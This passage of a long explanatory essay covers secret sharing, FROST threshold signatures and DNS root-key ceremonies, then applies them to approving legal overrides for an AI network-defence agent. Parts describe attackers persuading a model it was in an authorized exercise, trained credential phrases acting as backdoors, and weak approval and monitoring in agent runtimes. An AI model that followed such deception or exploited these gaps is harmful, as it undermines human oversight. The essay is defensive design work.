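One way to make a judge's key indispensable is to put several locks on one door and give each keyholder a different key, but the number of locks soon becomes impractical. In *How to Share a Secret*, Shamir (1979) cites a puzzle about eleven scientists who want any six of them, but no five, to be able to open a cabinet. Every group of five must lack the key to at least one lock. Two different groups can't lack the same key, because together they contain at least six scientists, who should be able to open the cabinet. Eleven scientists can form 462 groups of five, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

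The cryptographer Adi Shamir devised a method that uses arithmetic instead of locks to split a secret number into n shares, one for each keyholder. Any k shares are enough to recover the secret, but k − 1 shares reveal nothing about it. Cryptographers call this a k-of-n threshold.

### Shamir's scheme

It takes two points to determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three keyholders should be able to recover it. A dealer, the person or computer that creates the shares, picks a random slope, say 5, which gives the line f(x) = 7 + 5x. The secret is the line's height at x = 0, and the three keyholders receive its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 as their shares.

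The dealer calculates modulo 17, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17, so the heights 12, 17 and 22 become the shares 12, 0 and 5.

Keyholders 1 and 3 can together recover the secret using f(0) = (3/2) × f(1) − (1/2) × f(3). Modulo 17, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1. So 3/2 becomes 10 and −1/2 becomes 8. The keyholders compute 12 × 10 + 5 × 8 = 160, which leaves a remainder of 7, the secret.

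Keyholder 1 alone knows only that the line passes through 12 at x = 1. A secret of 0 would require a slope of 12, a secret of 1 would require a slope of 11, and so on, with exactly one slope for each of the 17 possible secrets. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, all 17 secrets remain equally likely, and keyholder 1 cannot narrow them down with any amount of computing power. The scheme needs remainders because with ordinary whole numbers and a positive slope, keyholder 1 could work out that the secret was less than 12.

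For a threshold of three, the dealer uses a parabola, which three points determine. For a threshold of k, the dealer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1, and the same argument applies to any k − 1 shares. Real systems replace 17 with a prime number so large that guessing is hopeless.

The values of k and n determine how many shares can be lost or stolen before the scheme fails. With a 3-of-5 threshold, the keyholders can still recover the secret if two shares are lost, and a thief with two shares cannot recover it. Any three keyholders can act without the other two, or block them by refusing to take part.

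### One official from each institution

A plain threshold sets how many keyholders must take part, but not which institutions they come from. Suppose the agency, a court and an inspectorate set up by the legislature each supply three keyholders, and an override should need one from each. A 3-of-9 threshold would not enforce this, because only 27 of the 84 possible groups of three include all three institutions. The other 57 could also authorize an override, including one group made up entirely of agency officials.

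The access structure, the full list of combinations that suffice, must leave out those 57 groups. The dealer can do this by first splitting the secret into three numbers that add up to it. If the secret is 7, the dealer might pick 4 and 11 at random and then choose 9, because 4 + 11 + 9 = 24, which is 7 modulo 17. The agency gets 4, the court 11 and the inspectorate 9. If the agency and the court conspire, they know two of the numbers, but the third could be anything, so they learn nothing about the secret.

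Each institution then shares its own number internally. If any one judge may act for the court, every judge on the roster gets a copy of the 11. If the court wants two of its three judges to agree, the dealer can share the 11 with Shamir's scheme, for instance with the line 11 + 3x, which gives the judges 14, 0 and 3. With identical copies, the court can easily find a substitute judge at night, but a thief needs only one copy to obtain the court's part, and nobody can tell afterwards which judge used it.

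Gustavus Simmons developed schemes of this kind at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, Simmons (1990) treats Shamir's thresholds as a generalization of two-person control over nuclear weapons, then lists what real applications need beyond them. One example is a treaty under which an action requires two members of a Russian team and two of an American team, so extra Americans can't substitute for a missing Russian. This has the same effect as the dual key on the Thor missiles.

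Simmons also describes shares that keyholders receive in advance but can't use, even all together, until higher command sends one more piece of information. Staff can distribute and check the shares in calm conditions, so that only a short message is needed in a crisis. A legislature might like this arrangement for overrides because it could keep them impossible until someone declared an emergency. But whoever held the last piece could block every override by withholding it.

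Another variation gives some keyholders more shares than others. Shamir imagined a company whose president holds three shares, each vice-president two and each other executive one, with a threshold of three, so the president can sign alone. Simmons objected that this makes the most senior people guard the most secret information. A worse problem for overrides is that anyone with enough shares to meet the threshold would have sole authority, while outsiders might know only that the system requires three shares.

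### The danger of rebuilding the key

In Shamir's example, a company signs checks with a key split into shares. Three executives insert magnetic cards holding their shares into a device, which rebuilds the key, signs the check and destroys the key. Shamir points out that the device holds no secrets between uses, so the company doesn't need to protect it from inspection. The company does need to protect it from alteration, because someone who changed its program to keep a copy of the key could sign checks forever without the cards.

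An agency that rebuilt an override key this way would run the greatest risk during its first real emergency. Until then, a thief would have to steal several shares. Once the keyholders had combined their shares, whoever controlled the computer used to combine them could approve overrides alone. In the network-defence example, an intruder is already inside the agency's network when the keyholders send their shares.

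A dishonest keyholder can also cheat while the secret is being rebuilt. Suppose keyholder 3 submits 6 instead of 5. The calculation now gives 12 × 10 + 6 × 8 = 168, which is 15 modulo 17. Keyholder 3 knows that the false share added 8 and can subtract it to get the true secret, 7, while keyholder 1 has a useless number. Simmons lists schemes that detect or correct false shares, but correcting them takes more participants.

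### Signing without assembling the key

Threshold signatures let keyholders sign without reassembling the key in one place. Each keyholder uses a share to compute part of a digital signature, and the parts combine into a signature that the whole key could have produced. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591; Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies a leading version.

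FROST splits the work of producing a Schnorr signature among several parties. In the ordinary version, a single signer has a secret number s and publishes the public key P = s × B, where B is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Nobody knows a practical way to compute s from P. To sign a message, the signer picks a fresh random number r and computes R = r × B. A hash function, which scrambles data into a number of fixed size, then turns R, P and the message into a number c. The signature consists of R and z = r + c × s, where the random r keeps the signature from revealing s. Anyone can check the signature by testing whether z × B equals R + c × P.

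The formula for z uses only addition and multiplication, so several people can each compute part of it and add the results. Suppose the key is 7, as before, with the shares 12 and 5 and the multipliers 10 and 8, and let c be 3. Keyholder 1 picks the random number 2 and computes 2 + 3 × 10 × 12 = 362, which is 5 modulo 17. Keyholder 3 picks 9 and computes 9 + 3 × 8 × 5 = 129, which is 10 modulo 17. The two results add up to 15. A single signer with the whole key and the random number 2 + 9 = 11 would compute 11 + 3 × 7 = 32, which is also 15 modulo 17. The keyholders therefore get the same result without revealing their shares or putting the whole key on any computer.

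FROST does this in two rounds, with a server called the coordinator passing messages between the signers:

1. Each signer's device picks two random numbers, multiplies each by B, and sends the results to the coordinator as commitments.
2. The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments. Each signer checks the message and returns a part of the signature. The coordinator adds up the parts and publishes the result.

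The second random number protects against forgery. Each device multiplies it by a "binding factor" computed from the message, the commitments and the public key. This ties the device's part of the signature to one message and one group of signers. In some earlier designs, an attacker who ran many signing sessions at once could combine parts from different sessions into a signature on a message that nobody had approved.

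The coordinator can delay a signature or prevent it but can't forge one. It can also identify a signer who sends a false part, which Shamir's basic scheme can't do. If a signer's device uses the same random numbers for several orders, anyone who can solve a few equations can work out the device's share of the key. An agency should therefore be careful about restoring a signing device from a backup, which might bring back old random numbers.

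### Keys that nobody has ever held

Splitting the key is pointless if the dealer kept a copy. The specification by Connolly and colleagues doesn't cover how to create keys, except in an appendix that relies on a trusted dealer. Keyholders can do without a trusted dealer if each of them picks a random line and sends every keyholder one point on it. Each keyholder then adds up the points they receive.

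| Line | Point for keyholder 1 | Point for keyholder 2 | Point for keyholder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholder 1 picks 2 + 3x | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Keyholder 2 picks 1 + 6x | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| Keyholder 3 picks 4 + 13x | 0 | 13 | 9 |
| Total, modulo 17 | 12 | 0 | 5 |

The three lines add up to 7 + 5x, so the keyholders end with the same shares as before. But nobody has seen the 7, because each keyholder knows only one of the numbers 2, 1 and 4 that add up to it. In a full version, the keyholders also publish commitments to their lines, which let the others check the points and compute the public key. Each keyholder must prove that they know the numbers behind their commitments, so that the last to publish can't choose a line that cancels out everyone else's.

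A similar trick stops a thief from combining old shares with new ones. Shamir noted that a dealer can replace all the shares without changing the secret by using a new polynomial with the same value at x = 0. Keyholders can do this themselves by adding a random line that passes through the origin. If they add 4x, the shares 12, 0 and 5 become 16, 8 and 0, and the secret is still 7. A thief who combines keyholder 1's old share with keyholder 3's new one computes 12 × 10 + 0 × 8 = 120, which is 1 modulo 17, and learns nothing about the secret. The public key stays the same, so nobody has to reconfigure the policy gate.

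Refreshing works only if keyholders delete their old shares, including copies in backups. It doesn't stop an intruder who still has access to a keyholder's computer from stealing the new share. It also doesn't help once enough shares from the same period have leaked. If two of the three keyholders leave the agency in the same month and keep their shares, they can sign together until the agency replaces the key itself.

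### A signature on one order

The enabling code of a permissive action link unlocks the weapon no matter who enters it or why. If keyholders used Shamir's scheme to rebuild a similar code for the policy gate, anyone who saw the code could reuse it until the agency changed it. A code rebuilt to approve entry to the company's server would also allow entry to the hospital's.

A signature applies to only one message. The keyholders would sign an order that names the agent, the server and the program, sets start and end times, and carries a unique serial number. If an intruder changes the server's name, the signature no longer matches. If the intruder sends the same order twice, the gate rejects the second copy because its serial number has already been used. The gate stores only the public key, so copying its contents would not help a thief approve anything.

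*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a signed token for AI agents that follows much of this pattern. The token records who authorized a task, what the authorization covers, which session it belongs to and when it expires. It lasts 24 hours by default, but Dalugoda recommends minutes for sensitive uses. A stolen token works only in its original session and only until it expires. The protocol records the scope of an authorization but doesn't enforce it, so something like a policy gate would have to do that.

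When a task needs two people's approval, Dalugoda has the first person sign a token and the second sign another that refers to it, instead of using a threshold signature. This simpler approach has a strong advantage for overrides, because a FROST signature proves that enough keyholders signed but doesn't identify them. An inspector investigating an abusive override will want to know which official and which judge approved it. Separate signatures also let the agency replace one keyholder's key without changing the others.

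Threshold signatures are more useful inside an institution. Any two of a court's three judges could produce its signature, and the court could substitute one judge for another without telling the agency. An outsider who saw the signature would not learn which judges to threaten, though the court should keep a sealed record of who signed. The gate would then require three ordinary-looking signatures, one each from the agency, the court and the inspectorate. This enforces the same access structure as the three summands and makes each institution answerable for its own approval. But the gate's program enforces the rule, so an administrator who can edit the program can reduce the requirement from three signatures to one. If the three institutions jointly held a single split key, the administrator could not bypass them with that edit, but could still do so by replacing the gate's public key.

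### NIST's search for threshold schemes

RFC 9591 is not an official standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose cryptographic standards federal agencies follow, is still collecting proposals for threshold schemes. In January 2026, NIST asked researchers to submit threshold versions of its existing algorithms and of some newer ones (Brandão and Peralta, 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*). NIST aims to build a body of reference material for later recommendations.

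Teams first had to submit short previews and give talks about them. NIST received 26 previews in the first round, 10 in the second and 24 in the third, which ended in October 2026. They include FROST and several methods for creating keys without a dealer. Teams next submit complete packages, with a full specification, open-source code, performance tests and a statement about patents. As of late November, NIST had not confirmed the deadlines.

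The call requires teams to prove that a scheme stays secure when corrupt participants break the protocol's rules, and to give technical arguments that it withstands an attacker who chooses whom to corrupt while the protocol is running (Brandão 2025, *Security of threshold schemes in the Threshold Call*). Brandão and Peralta also require a discussion of how a scheme would recover from attackers who move from one participant to another over time, which is the problem that refreshing addresses.

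Some versions of FROST produce signatures that software for the established Ed25519 algorithm can check, so an agency that adopted threshold signatures now could run standard code at the policy gate. But no standard would cover the procedure the keyholders use to make the signature, which is another reason to begin with separate signatures.

### How strong the keys are

Splitting a private key protects it against theft, but not against an attacker who can calculate it from the public key, which anyone can see. Such an attacker doesn't need to rob or threaten a keyholder.

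Public attacks on the older RSA system improved quickly in September 2026. An RSA public key is the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. On 3 September, Eric Lu factored an 862-bit number. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, rates a key of that size at about 74 bits of security, so breaking it takes roughly 2 to the power of 74 steps. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to factor an 896-bit number and published the two primes (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*). According to Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, conventional computers still cannot break 2048-bit keys.

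The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) attributes the records to faster engineering on graphics processors and estimates that a 2048-bit key is about 35 billion times harder to break than the 896-bit one. Keys of 1024 bits are much weaker, and Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper ways to attack them. An agency should not protect overrides with a 1024-bit key, however many people share it. Brandão and Peralta ask for about 128 bits of security, which would take about 18 quadrillion times as much work to break as Lu's number.

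FROST relies on elliptic curves, so progress in factoring does not threaten it directly. A large quantum computer would break both FROST and systems based on factoring. NIST has a standard signature, ML-DSA, that should resist such a computer, but it is harder to split than Schnorr's. An ML-DSA signer has to keep certain numbers small and discard any attempt that would leak information about the key. Several signers cannot easily do this together without showing one another the discarded attempts. Three teams in NIST's process, Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, have previewed ways to do it. PQShield's *We are speaking at MPTS 2026* describes Mithril as using secret sharing with short shares. Other teams propose splitting different post-quantum signatures. All of these schemes are still at the preview stage.

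There is also new uncertainty about lattices, the mathematical structures on which ML-DSA depends. Raw Story's *'Very significant': Cryptographer claims he's seen Anthropic's AI code-breaking paper* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi claimed to have seen an unreleased Anthropic paper with a major code-breaking result. By the next day CIRG, a panel of 21 cryptographers that assesses such discoveries, had published a statement, "Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography". An agency should study that assessment before it relies on ML-DSA alone.

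It could have each institution sign every override twice, once with an elliptic-curve key and once with an ordinary ML-DSA key, and have the gate require both, so that a forger would have to break two unrelated systems. Future computers also threaten overrides less than they threaten encrypted messages. Someone can record a secret message today and decrypt it in ten years, but a forged override won't work once the agency has retired the key.

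### The internet's root key

The best public example of split custody is the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates internet names into numerical addresses. Computers check that DNS answers are genuine by following a chain of signatures back to this single key. The key is managed by the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which is operated by Public Technical Identifiers, an affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names.

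About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet in a secure facility in El Segundo, California, or Culpeper, Virginia, to use the key. They follow a published script, and anyone can watch online. ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021) gives the number of volunteers as 21, in two groups. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) and IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* set out what each group does:

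| Role | People | What each keeps | How many must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto officer | 14, seven for each facility | A metal key to a safe deposit box at the facility, which holds a smart card | Three of seven, to switch on the signing device |
| Recovery key share holder | 7 | A smart card with a share of the key that encrypts the backups | Five of seven, to restore the root key after a disaster |

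The volunteers must come from separate organizations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that handles the next key down the chain. Other people control access to the safes. Every smart card has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes in its policy. Protection openly depends on possession of the cards rather than on the PIN, which makes this different from the Minuteman's eight zeros despite the resemblance.

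Only the backups use secret sharing. The signing device contains the complete root key, and three smart cards switch it on, so a thief who could open the device would not need the cards. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by one of the volunteers, explains that the device never connects to a network and can destroy the key if it detects tampering. Its response to tampering also resembles that of a late-model permissive action link. IANA's policy limits what the key may sign to one kind of record, and each signature is valid for at most 21 days.

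This system failed on 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony IANA had scheduled in El Segundo. Workers were replacing the locks on the safes when one lock failed, and the safe that held the signing devices would not open. According to Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Management in 2020*, the combination was right but the bolt did not move. A locksmith spent about 20 hours over two days drilling into the safe and set off some of its defences against burglars.

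A volunteer's account in APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) adds that three of the crypto officers, the minimum required, were able to stay. They held the ceremony on the evening of 15 February, already the 16th in universal time, which is why Davies counts a delay of four days. The delay didn't disrupt the internet because the ceremony produced signatures for April to June. An agency can't prepare overrides months ahead because it doesn't know which server an attacker will use.

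Replacing the root key takes far longer, because computers around the world store its public half. IANA published a new key in January 2025 and switched to it on 11 October 2026. According to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, the switch went as planned, although ICANN had received reports of problems on some systems. An agency with one policy gate could replace its public key in minutes. If thousands of agents each carried a copy, the agency would have good reason to refresh the shares and keep the same public key.

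The pandemic caused a more serious problem two months after the safe failed. Most of the volunteers could not travel, so four of the seven crypto officers sent their credentials to stand-ins in Los Angeles. Everyone in the room on 23 April 2020 worked for ICANN or its affiliate, but the volunteers watched by video and could interrupt. The group signed nine months of material instead of the usual three, so that IANA would not need another ceremony until 2021. Davies called the worldwide dispersal of roles "basically your worst enemy" when recovering from such an event.

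The staff could have proceeded without the volunteers' cooperation by drilling open their boxes, as they had done with those of two departing volunteers. IANA accepts this because it designed the system mainly to prevent undetected access, and it can replace the key if it learns that someone has reached it. That reasoning does not apply to overrides, because an agent can do damage within minutes of a forged approval, before anyone notices the tampering.

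Davies also acknowledges that IANA had not clearly defined when it could hold a ceremony without enough volunteers present. IANA revised its rules that spring, and ICANN's board approved them. An agency should settle the same question before it issues the first key. Otherwise the officials who want an override will decide, in the middle of an attack, whether they can proceed without the judge.

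## How an approved override would reach and bind an AI agent

Suppose a senior agency official and a duty judge agree that the network-defence agent may break into the company's server for two hours. Their agreement has to change what that agent does to that server during those two hours, and nothing else.

### One override from request to expiry

The process starts when the agent refuses to enter the server. It reports where the erasure commands come from, identifies the law that forbids entry, and proposes an action. Software the agent can't alter then turns the proposal into an order with fixed fields. If the agent wrote the order itself, an intruder who had misled the agent could influence the wording the officials sign.

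| Field | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The public key of one network-defence agent | Another agent using the order |
| Legal limit lifted | The ban on entering a private computer without permission | The agent treating other laws as suspended |
| Permitted action | Log in, stop one named program, log out | Copying files or passwords |
| Target | The server's address and the key that identifies it | Entry to a different server |
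| Start and end | 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. | Use after the emergency |
| Serial number | 0417 | A second use of the same order |

Most of these fields have counterparts in the design that *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes for letting AI agents log in to online services. A person signs a "mandate" that names the agent's key, the services it may use, the actions it may take and an expiry time. Ganesan has not yet fully built the system. The mandate grants only ordinary permissions, so it has no field for a law. An override needs a field for the law it lifts, because a single act can break several laws. If the order lifts only the ban on unauthorized entry, the agent still has to obey privacy law while it is inside the server.

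The permitted action is the hardest field to fill in. The agent has never been inside the server, so it may not know what the program is called or what else depends on it. The officials could issue two orders. The first would let the agent inspect the server without changing anything, and the second would let it stop a particular program once it has reported what it found. Ganesan makes a similar division, in which the mandate covers routine actions and each high-risk action needs its own new approval. The second order takes extra time, but it lets the officials base their approval on what the agent found.

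The official and the judge each sign the finished order, and the court may use a threshold signature to produce its own. The policy gate checks both signatures and confirms that neither signer has withdrawn the order, that the current time falls within the two hours, and that the serial number is new. The gate needs a clock that the agency's administrators can't set back, or an order might never expire. It also needs a record of used serial numbers that survives a restore from backup, or the gate could accept an order already used since that backup.

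To control what happens next, the gate has to make the connection itself and pass on the agent's commands, because it could not read commands inside an encrypted connection that the agent had opened. The gate compares the key the server presents with the key in the order. Ganesan's design also takes the service's identity from the live connection, not from the model. A model tricked into contacting a hospital therefore can't pass the hospital off as the company.

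The gate records every command it allows or refuses. Ganesan proposes signing such records with a key the agent can't use and including in each a hash of the previous record, so that nobody could delete or change an entry unnoticed. The services the agent contacts would hold copies of recent hashes. An administrator could still switch off the system, but others could prove that the records had a gap. For an override, the court and an inspector could hold the copies. The log would show what the agent sent to the company's server, but not everything the server did in response.

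At 4 a.m. the gate blocks the server again. It also has to cut any open connection, because a system that checks permission only when a connection starts would let the agent keep using it. If the agent has passed work to other agents, their permissions have to end too. Ganesan handles this by letting an agent pass on only part of its own authority, for no longer than that authority lasts.

The agency should also end the session and restart the agent without the order in its instructions. Otherwise, the agent's working memory will still contain a message permitting it to enter a private server, and an hour later it might treat that message as a precedent.

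### Where the check can sit

A law-following agent may have two locks, the refusal that its developer trained into the model and a gate outside it. An override has to open both. Designers could put the check on an override in at least five places:

| Place of the check | What the agency must trust | What a forged or leaked credential would do |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own judgment | The model's training and everything the model reads | A convincing story may work without any credential |
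| A trained response to a credential | The developer and everyone who has seen the credential | It could unlock every copy of the model until the developer retrains it |
| A policy gate | The gate's code, its administrators and its stored public keys | A thief with all the required signing keys could write valid orders until the agency replaced a key |
| A separate model | The second model and the information it receives | The second model might notice that a validly signed order makes no sense |
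| Secure hardware | The chip's maker and whoever can update its software | Stolen signing keys would still work, and a stolen update key could change the rules themselves |

The model's own judgment is the most flexible check and the easiest to deceive. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-linked group had used its model to attack about thirty organizations. The attackers had convinced the model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise, in effect forging an override without needing a key. A commentary from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy concludes that a safeguard inside a system shares that system's blind spots. It recommends keeping the model's refusals as a first layer but putting the binding check outside the model, where an attacker can't argue with it.

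A developer could instead train the model to drop a refusal whenever a particular credential appears. The credential would probably be a secret phrase, because checking a digital signature requires exact arithmetic on very long numbers, which ordinary code is better suited to do. Security researchers would call this trained response a backdoor. Like a reusable enabling code, the phrase would work for anyone who had seen it, even on a stolen copy of the model.

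Training might also teach the wrong lesson. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A model trained to enter one private server when it sees the phrase may learn that the phrase suspends the law in general.

A safer variant would have ordinary code check the signatures and write the result in a part of the model's input that users and web pages can't reach. The model would then rely on where the message came from, so a leaked phrase would no longer matter. But anyone who administered that code could fake the result, much as someone at xAI changed Grok's instructions.

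A policy gate can check signatures exactly and cannot be persuaded. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, compare six positions for the gate, from a filter beside the model to the service that receives the agent's request. A filter beside the model has more information about the task, but an agent can avoid it by calling its tools by another route. A check at the receiving service is much harder to avoid, but may show only that a valid credential has arrived. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks.

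Normally the receiving service makes the final decision on whether a request goes through. In a break-in, the agent is trying to get past the company's own access controls, so the gate at the agency's network exit is the last check that can stop a mistake.

The gate also has to check commands in combination. Surapani and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a sensitive file and then sends an email, where each step may be allowed but together they leak the file. On the company's server, the agent might read a configuration file to identify the right program and find a password there. A gate that recorded this could block any later command that used the password. Even then, the gate would bind only people who have to run the model through it.

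A separate model could judge whether a command serves the purpose of the order, which fixed rules do badly. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, had 15 language models approve or refuse another agent's actions. The models caught 30 percent of the attacks when they saw only the agent's own description of an action, and 98 percent when trusted software described it instead. They also refused 16 percent of the harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

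This supports using a second model as a veto if that model doesn't depend on the first model's account, but it is a poor reason to let the second model grant an override. Someone could deceive the second model with a false story, and if one developer made both models, the same story might deceive both. A Microsoft toolkit that Kodathala and colleagues tested follows this principle by not letting an AI model's opinion satisfy a step that requires a human.

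Secure hardware mainly protects the other checks. A chip can hold the gate's keys so that nobody can copy them, and can let an outsider verify which software is running. Ganesan defines four levels of assurance, from keys in ordinary software to keys in hardware that also isolates and measures the agent's code. An agency could require the highest level for any agent eligible for an override.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a more ambitious proposal, would give each AI chip an extra processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. This processor would monitor how the chip was used and block uses that broke agreed rules. Those in charge of the rules could change them with a signed update, which several institutions might have to sign.

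Such a processor could not easily enforce an order about the company's server, because it monitors calculations, not where a command is sent. It would be better suited to a simpler rule, such as running a certain model only when the model's output goes to an approved gate. That would apply the gate to people who might otherwise avoid it. But a thief with an unencrypted copy of the model could run it on older chips that lack the processor.

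For the network-defence agency, the gate should make the binding decision, with its keys in secure hardware and a separate model able to veto commands. The agent's own ability to refuse is still worth keeping in case someone tampers with the gate. That protection works only if the agent does not accept everything the gate allows, so the agent needs some way to judge an override for itself.

### How a model might recognize a legitimate override

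The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* makes legitimacy depend more on process than on rank. People inside the company who try to bypass its official processes for deciding how to train, oversee, deploy or correct Claude are not legitimate principals, and Claude does not owe them its usual support for human oversight. The same applies to anyone who has stolen the model. In either case, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive, but it should not deceive people, sabotage their work or resist being shut down.

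A law-following agent could apply the same rule to overrides. Without the judge's approval, an agency director would have no more authority to lift a legal limit than a stranger. The agent would refuse and report the attempt, but would not lock the director out of the network.

The rule works only if the model can detect that someone has bypassed the process, and an unauthorized line in its instructions may look exactly like an authorized one. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a later essay by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, includes claims of authority among the unsolved questions. Anthropic also concedes that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as the constitution describes. The constitution covers the company's own processes, so a government would have to describe its override procedure to the model just as clearly, or the model would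 have nothing to compare an order with.

OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026 leaves less to the model's judgment. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most of the Spec's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

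The firmest limits are "root" rules. In the version of the Spec that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier, no message from OpenAI, a developer or a user could override them, and a model that found two of them in conflict was to do nothing by default. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found this hierarchy essentially unchanged. Root rules still come only from the Spec, which now puts more emphasis on using them to prevent violations of applicable laws. It also bars the model from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden act.

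A government agency that uses OpenAI's model would presumably be a developer or a user in this hierarchy. If a root rule forbade the break-in, an order from the agency would not override it, even with two valid signatures. To allow the override, OpenAI would have to write the procedure into the Spec or supply the agency with a differently trained model.

This leaves no credential to steal, but it also means that every justified override would fail. A legislature could combine the approaches, allowing overrides of some laws but never of others, such as the law against murder. The agents in the campaign bus story would then have refused even if every keyholder had been corrupt. But this too depends on training, and Newsroom America reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

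Where the law does allow an override, a model could check several signs that an order is genuine. The most important is confirmation from ordinary code that both signatures are valid, sent through a channel that outsiders can't write to. The model could also check that the order involves two institutions, one target and a short period, as in the procedure it learned in training. If it is unsure, it could ask the court's duty office to confirm the order, using contact details it already had rather than those in the message.

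Under Claude's constitution, an approval relayed by an AI agent that lacks the authority to give it counts only as a report that someone approved. Before acting on an override, the model should therefore wait for the signed order itself.

Urgency is little help to the model in judging whether a request is legitimate, because real emergencies are urgent and impostors fake urgency. A request to switch off the log is much stronger evidence of fraud, since a legitimate override doesn't require it.

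### What the approvers see

A model, a gate and a chip can all work correctly and still carry out an act that no official meant to approve. A similar failure happened on 21 February 2025 at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bybit kept a large store of the currency ether in a wallet that required several people to sign each transaction. The signers used a web page run by Safe, a wallet software company, and saw what looked like a routine transfer to another Bybit wallet.

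Attackers had taken over the computer of a developer at Safe and altered the page. The transaction the signers actually approved gave the attackers control of the wallet, and they took about $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

The attackers misled the signers with an altered page, so they did not have to steal the signers' keys, forge a signature or threaten anyone. The signers also confirmed the transaction on separate hardware devices, but these did not show its effect in a form they could readily understand. Adding more signers would have helped only if at least one of them had checked the transaction by some other means, because the altered page would have misled the added signers too.

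Kodathala and colleagues set two conditions for an approval to protect against a compromised AI agent. Taking over the agent must not be enough to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that follows. Similarly, European payment rules make the code that confirms an online payment valid only for the amount and recipient that the payer saw.

Bybit's signatures committed to the exact transaction that went through, but the signers didn't know what it was. This is why Kodathala and colleagues also require trusted software to produce the display from the action itself, with any explanation by the agent clearly marked as untrusted.

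They then examined how ten agent runtimes, the software frameworks on which developers build agents, handle human approval. They tested nine and reviewed the published code of the tenth. They could test the link between approval and action in eight approval mechanisms. Three of these prevented anyone or anything other than the approver from changing the action after approval, one did so partly, and four did not.

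Approvals were also often reusable. In five cases, an approval worked only once in normal operation but worked again if someone restored the program to an earlier state. None of the seven mechanisms that could be tested for this limited how many approval requests an agent could raise in a single run, and in five runtimes the model could raise 20 at once. On the paper's reading, none of the runtimes produced a record of approval that an outsider could verify.

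Kodathala and colleagues audited what developers get by default, and they note that a careful team can close several of the gaps. Their audit did not cover proprietary products such as Claude Code and Cursor, so the results may not apply to the agents a government would buy. Even so, an agency should not assume that the "approve" button in its agent software is strong enough for an override.

Their own reference design stores the exact action before anyone approves it. The approver's device signs a hash of the stored action, and the system then carries out that stored version. If the agent sends a different version after approval, the system rejects it. An override gate could do the same with the order and any list of commands the officials have approved.

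The approvers also need a display that shows the information relevant to their decision. Surapani and colleagues consider a bare question such as "Allow this action?" useless. They want the approver to see the operation, its destination and exact details, the kinds of data involved, the limits of the agent's authority, and the sources that influenced the request. The approver should be able to narrow or edit the request as well as accept or refuse it. The list of sources may be most valuable to the judge. If it shows that the case against the company depends on one log that the intruder could have altered, the judge can ask for better evidence before signing.

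The benefit of a separate signing device is less clear. In the experiments by Kodathala and colleagues, approving on a second device had no measurable benefit beyond that of a trustworthy display on the agent's own computer. That comparison assumes the computer is trustworthy, and an agency with an intruder in its network can't safely assume that. The experiments also used simulated people and language models as approvers, so they can't show how often a tired official would notice a wrong address.

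Bybit's experience suggests that the agency and the court should read the order through different software. The two displays could come from different suppliers and run on computers managed by different administrators. Before signing, the official and the judge could read the target and the permitted action to each other over the phone. To deceive them, an attacker would then have to alter both displays in the same way.

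An accurate display can still be meaningless to the person reading it. The order identifies the server by an address and a long key, and a judge cannot tell from either whether the machine belongs to the company or to a hospital. A directory has to match them to a name, and anyone who can edit that directory can put the company's name beside the hospital's address. The court should therefore look up the owner in a source that neither the agency nor its agent maintains.

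## How far split authority resists theft, coercion and rogue insiders

Checking who owns the server against an independent source protects an honest judge from a misleading order. It doesn't help if a thief has the judge's signing key, if someone has threatened the judge, or if the judge wants the break-in for private reasons. Splitting the override among several keyholders is meant to help in all three cases, because an attacker then has to succeed several times. How much it helps depends mostly on whether compromising one keyholder makes it easier to compromise the next.

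### The chance of losing enough keys

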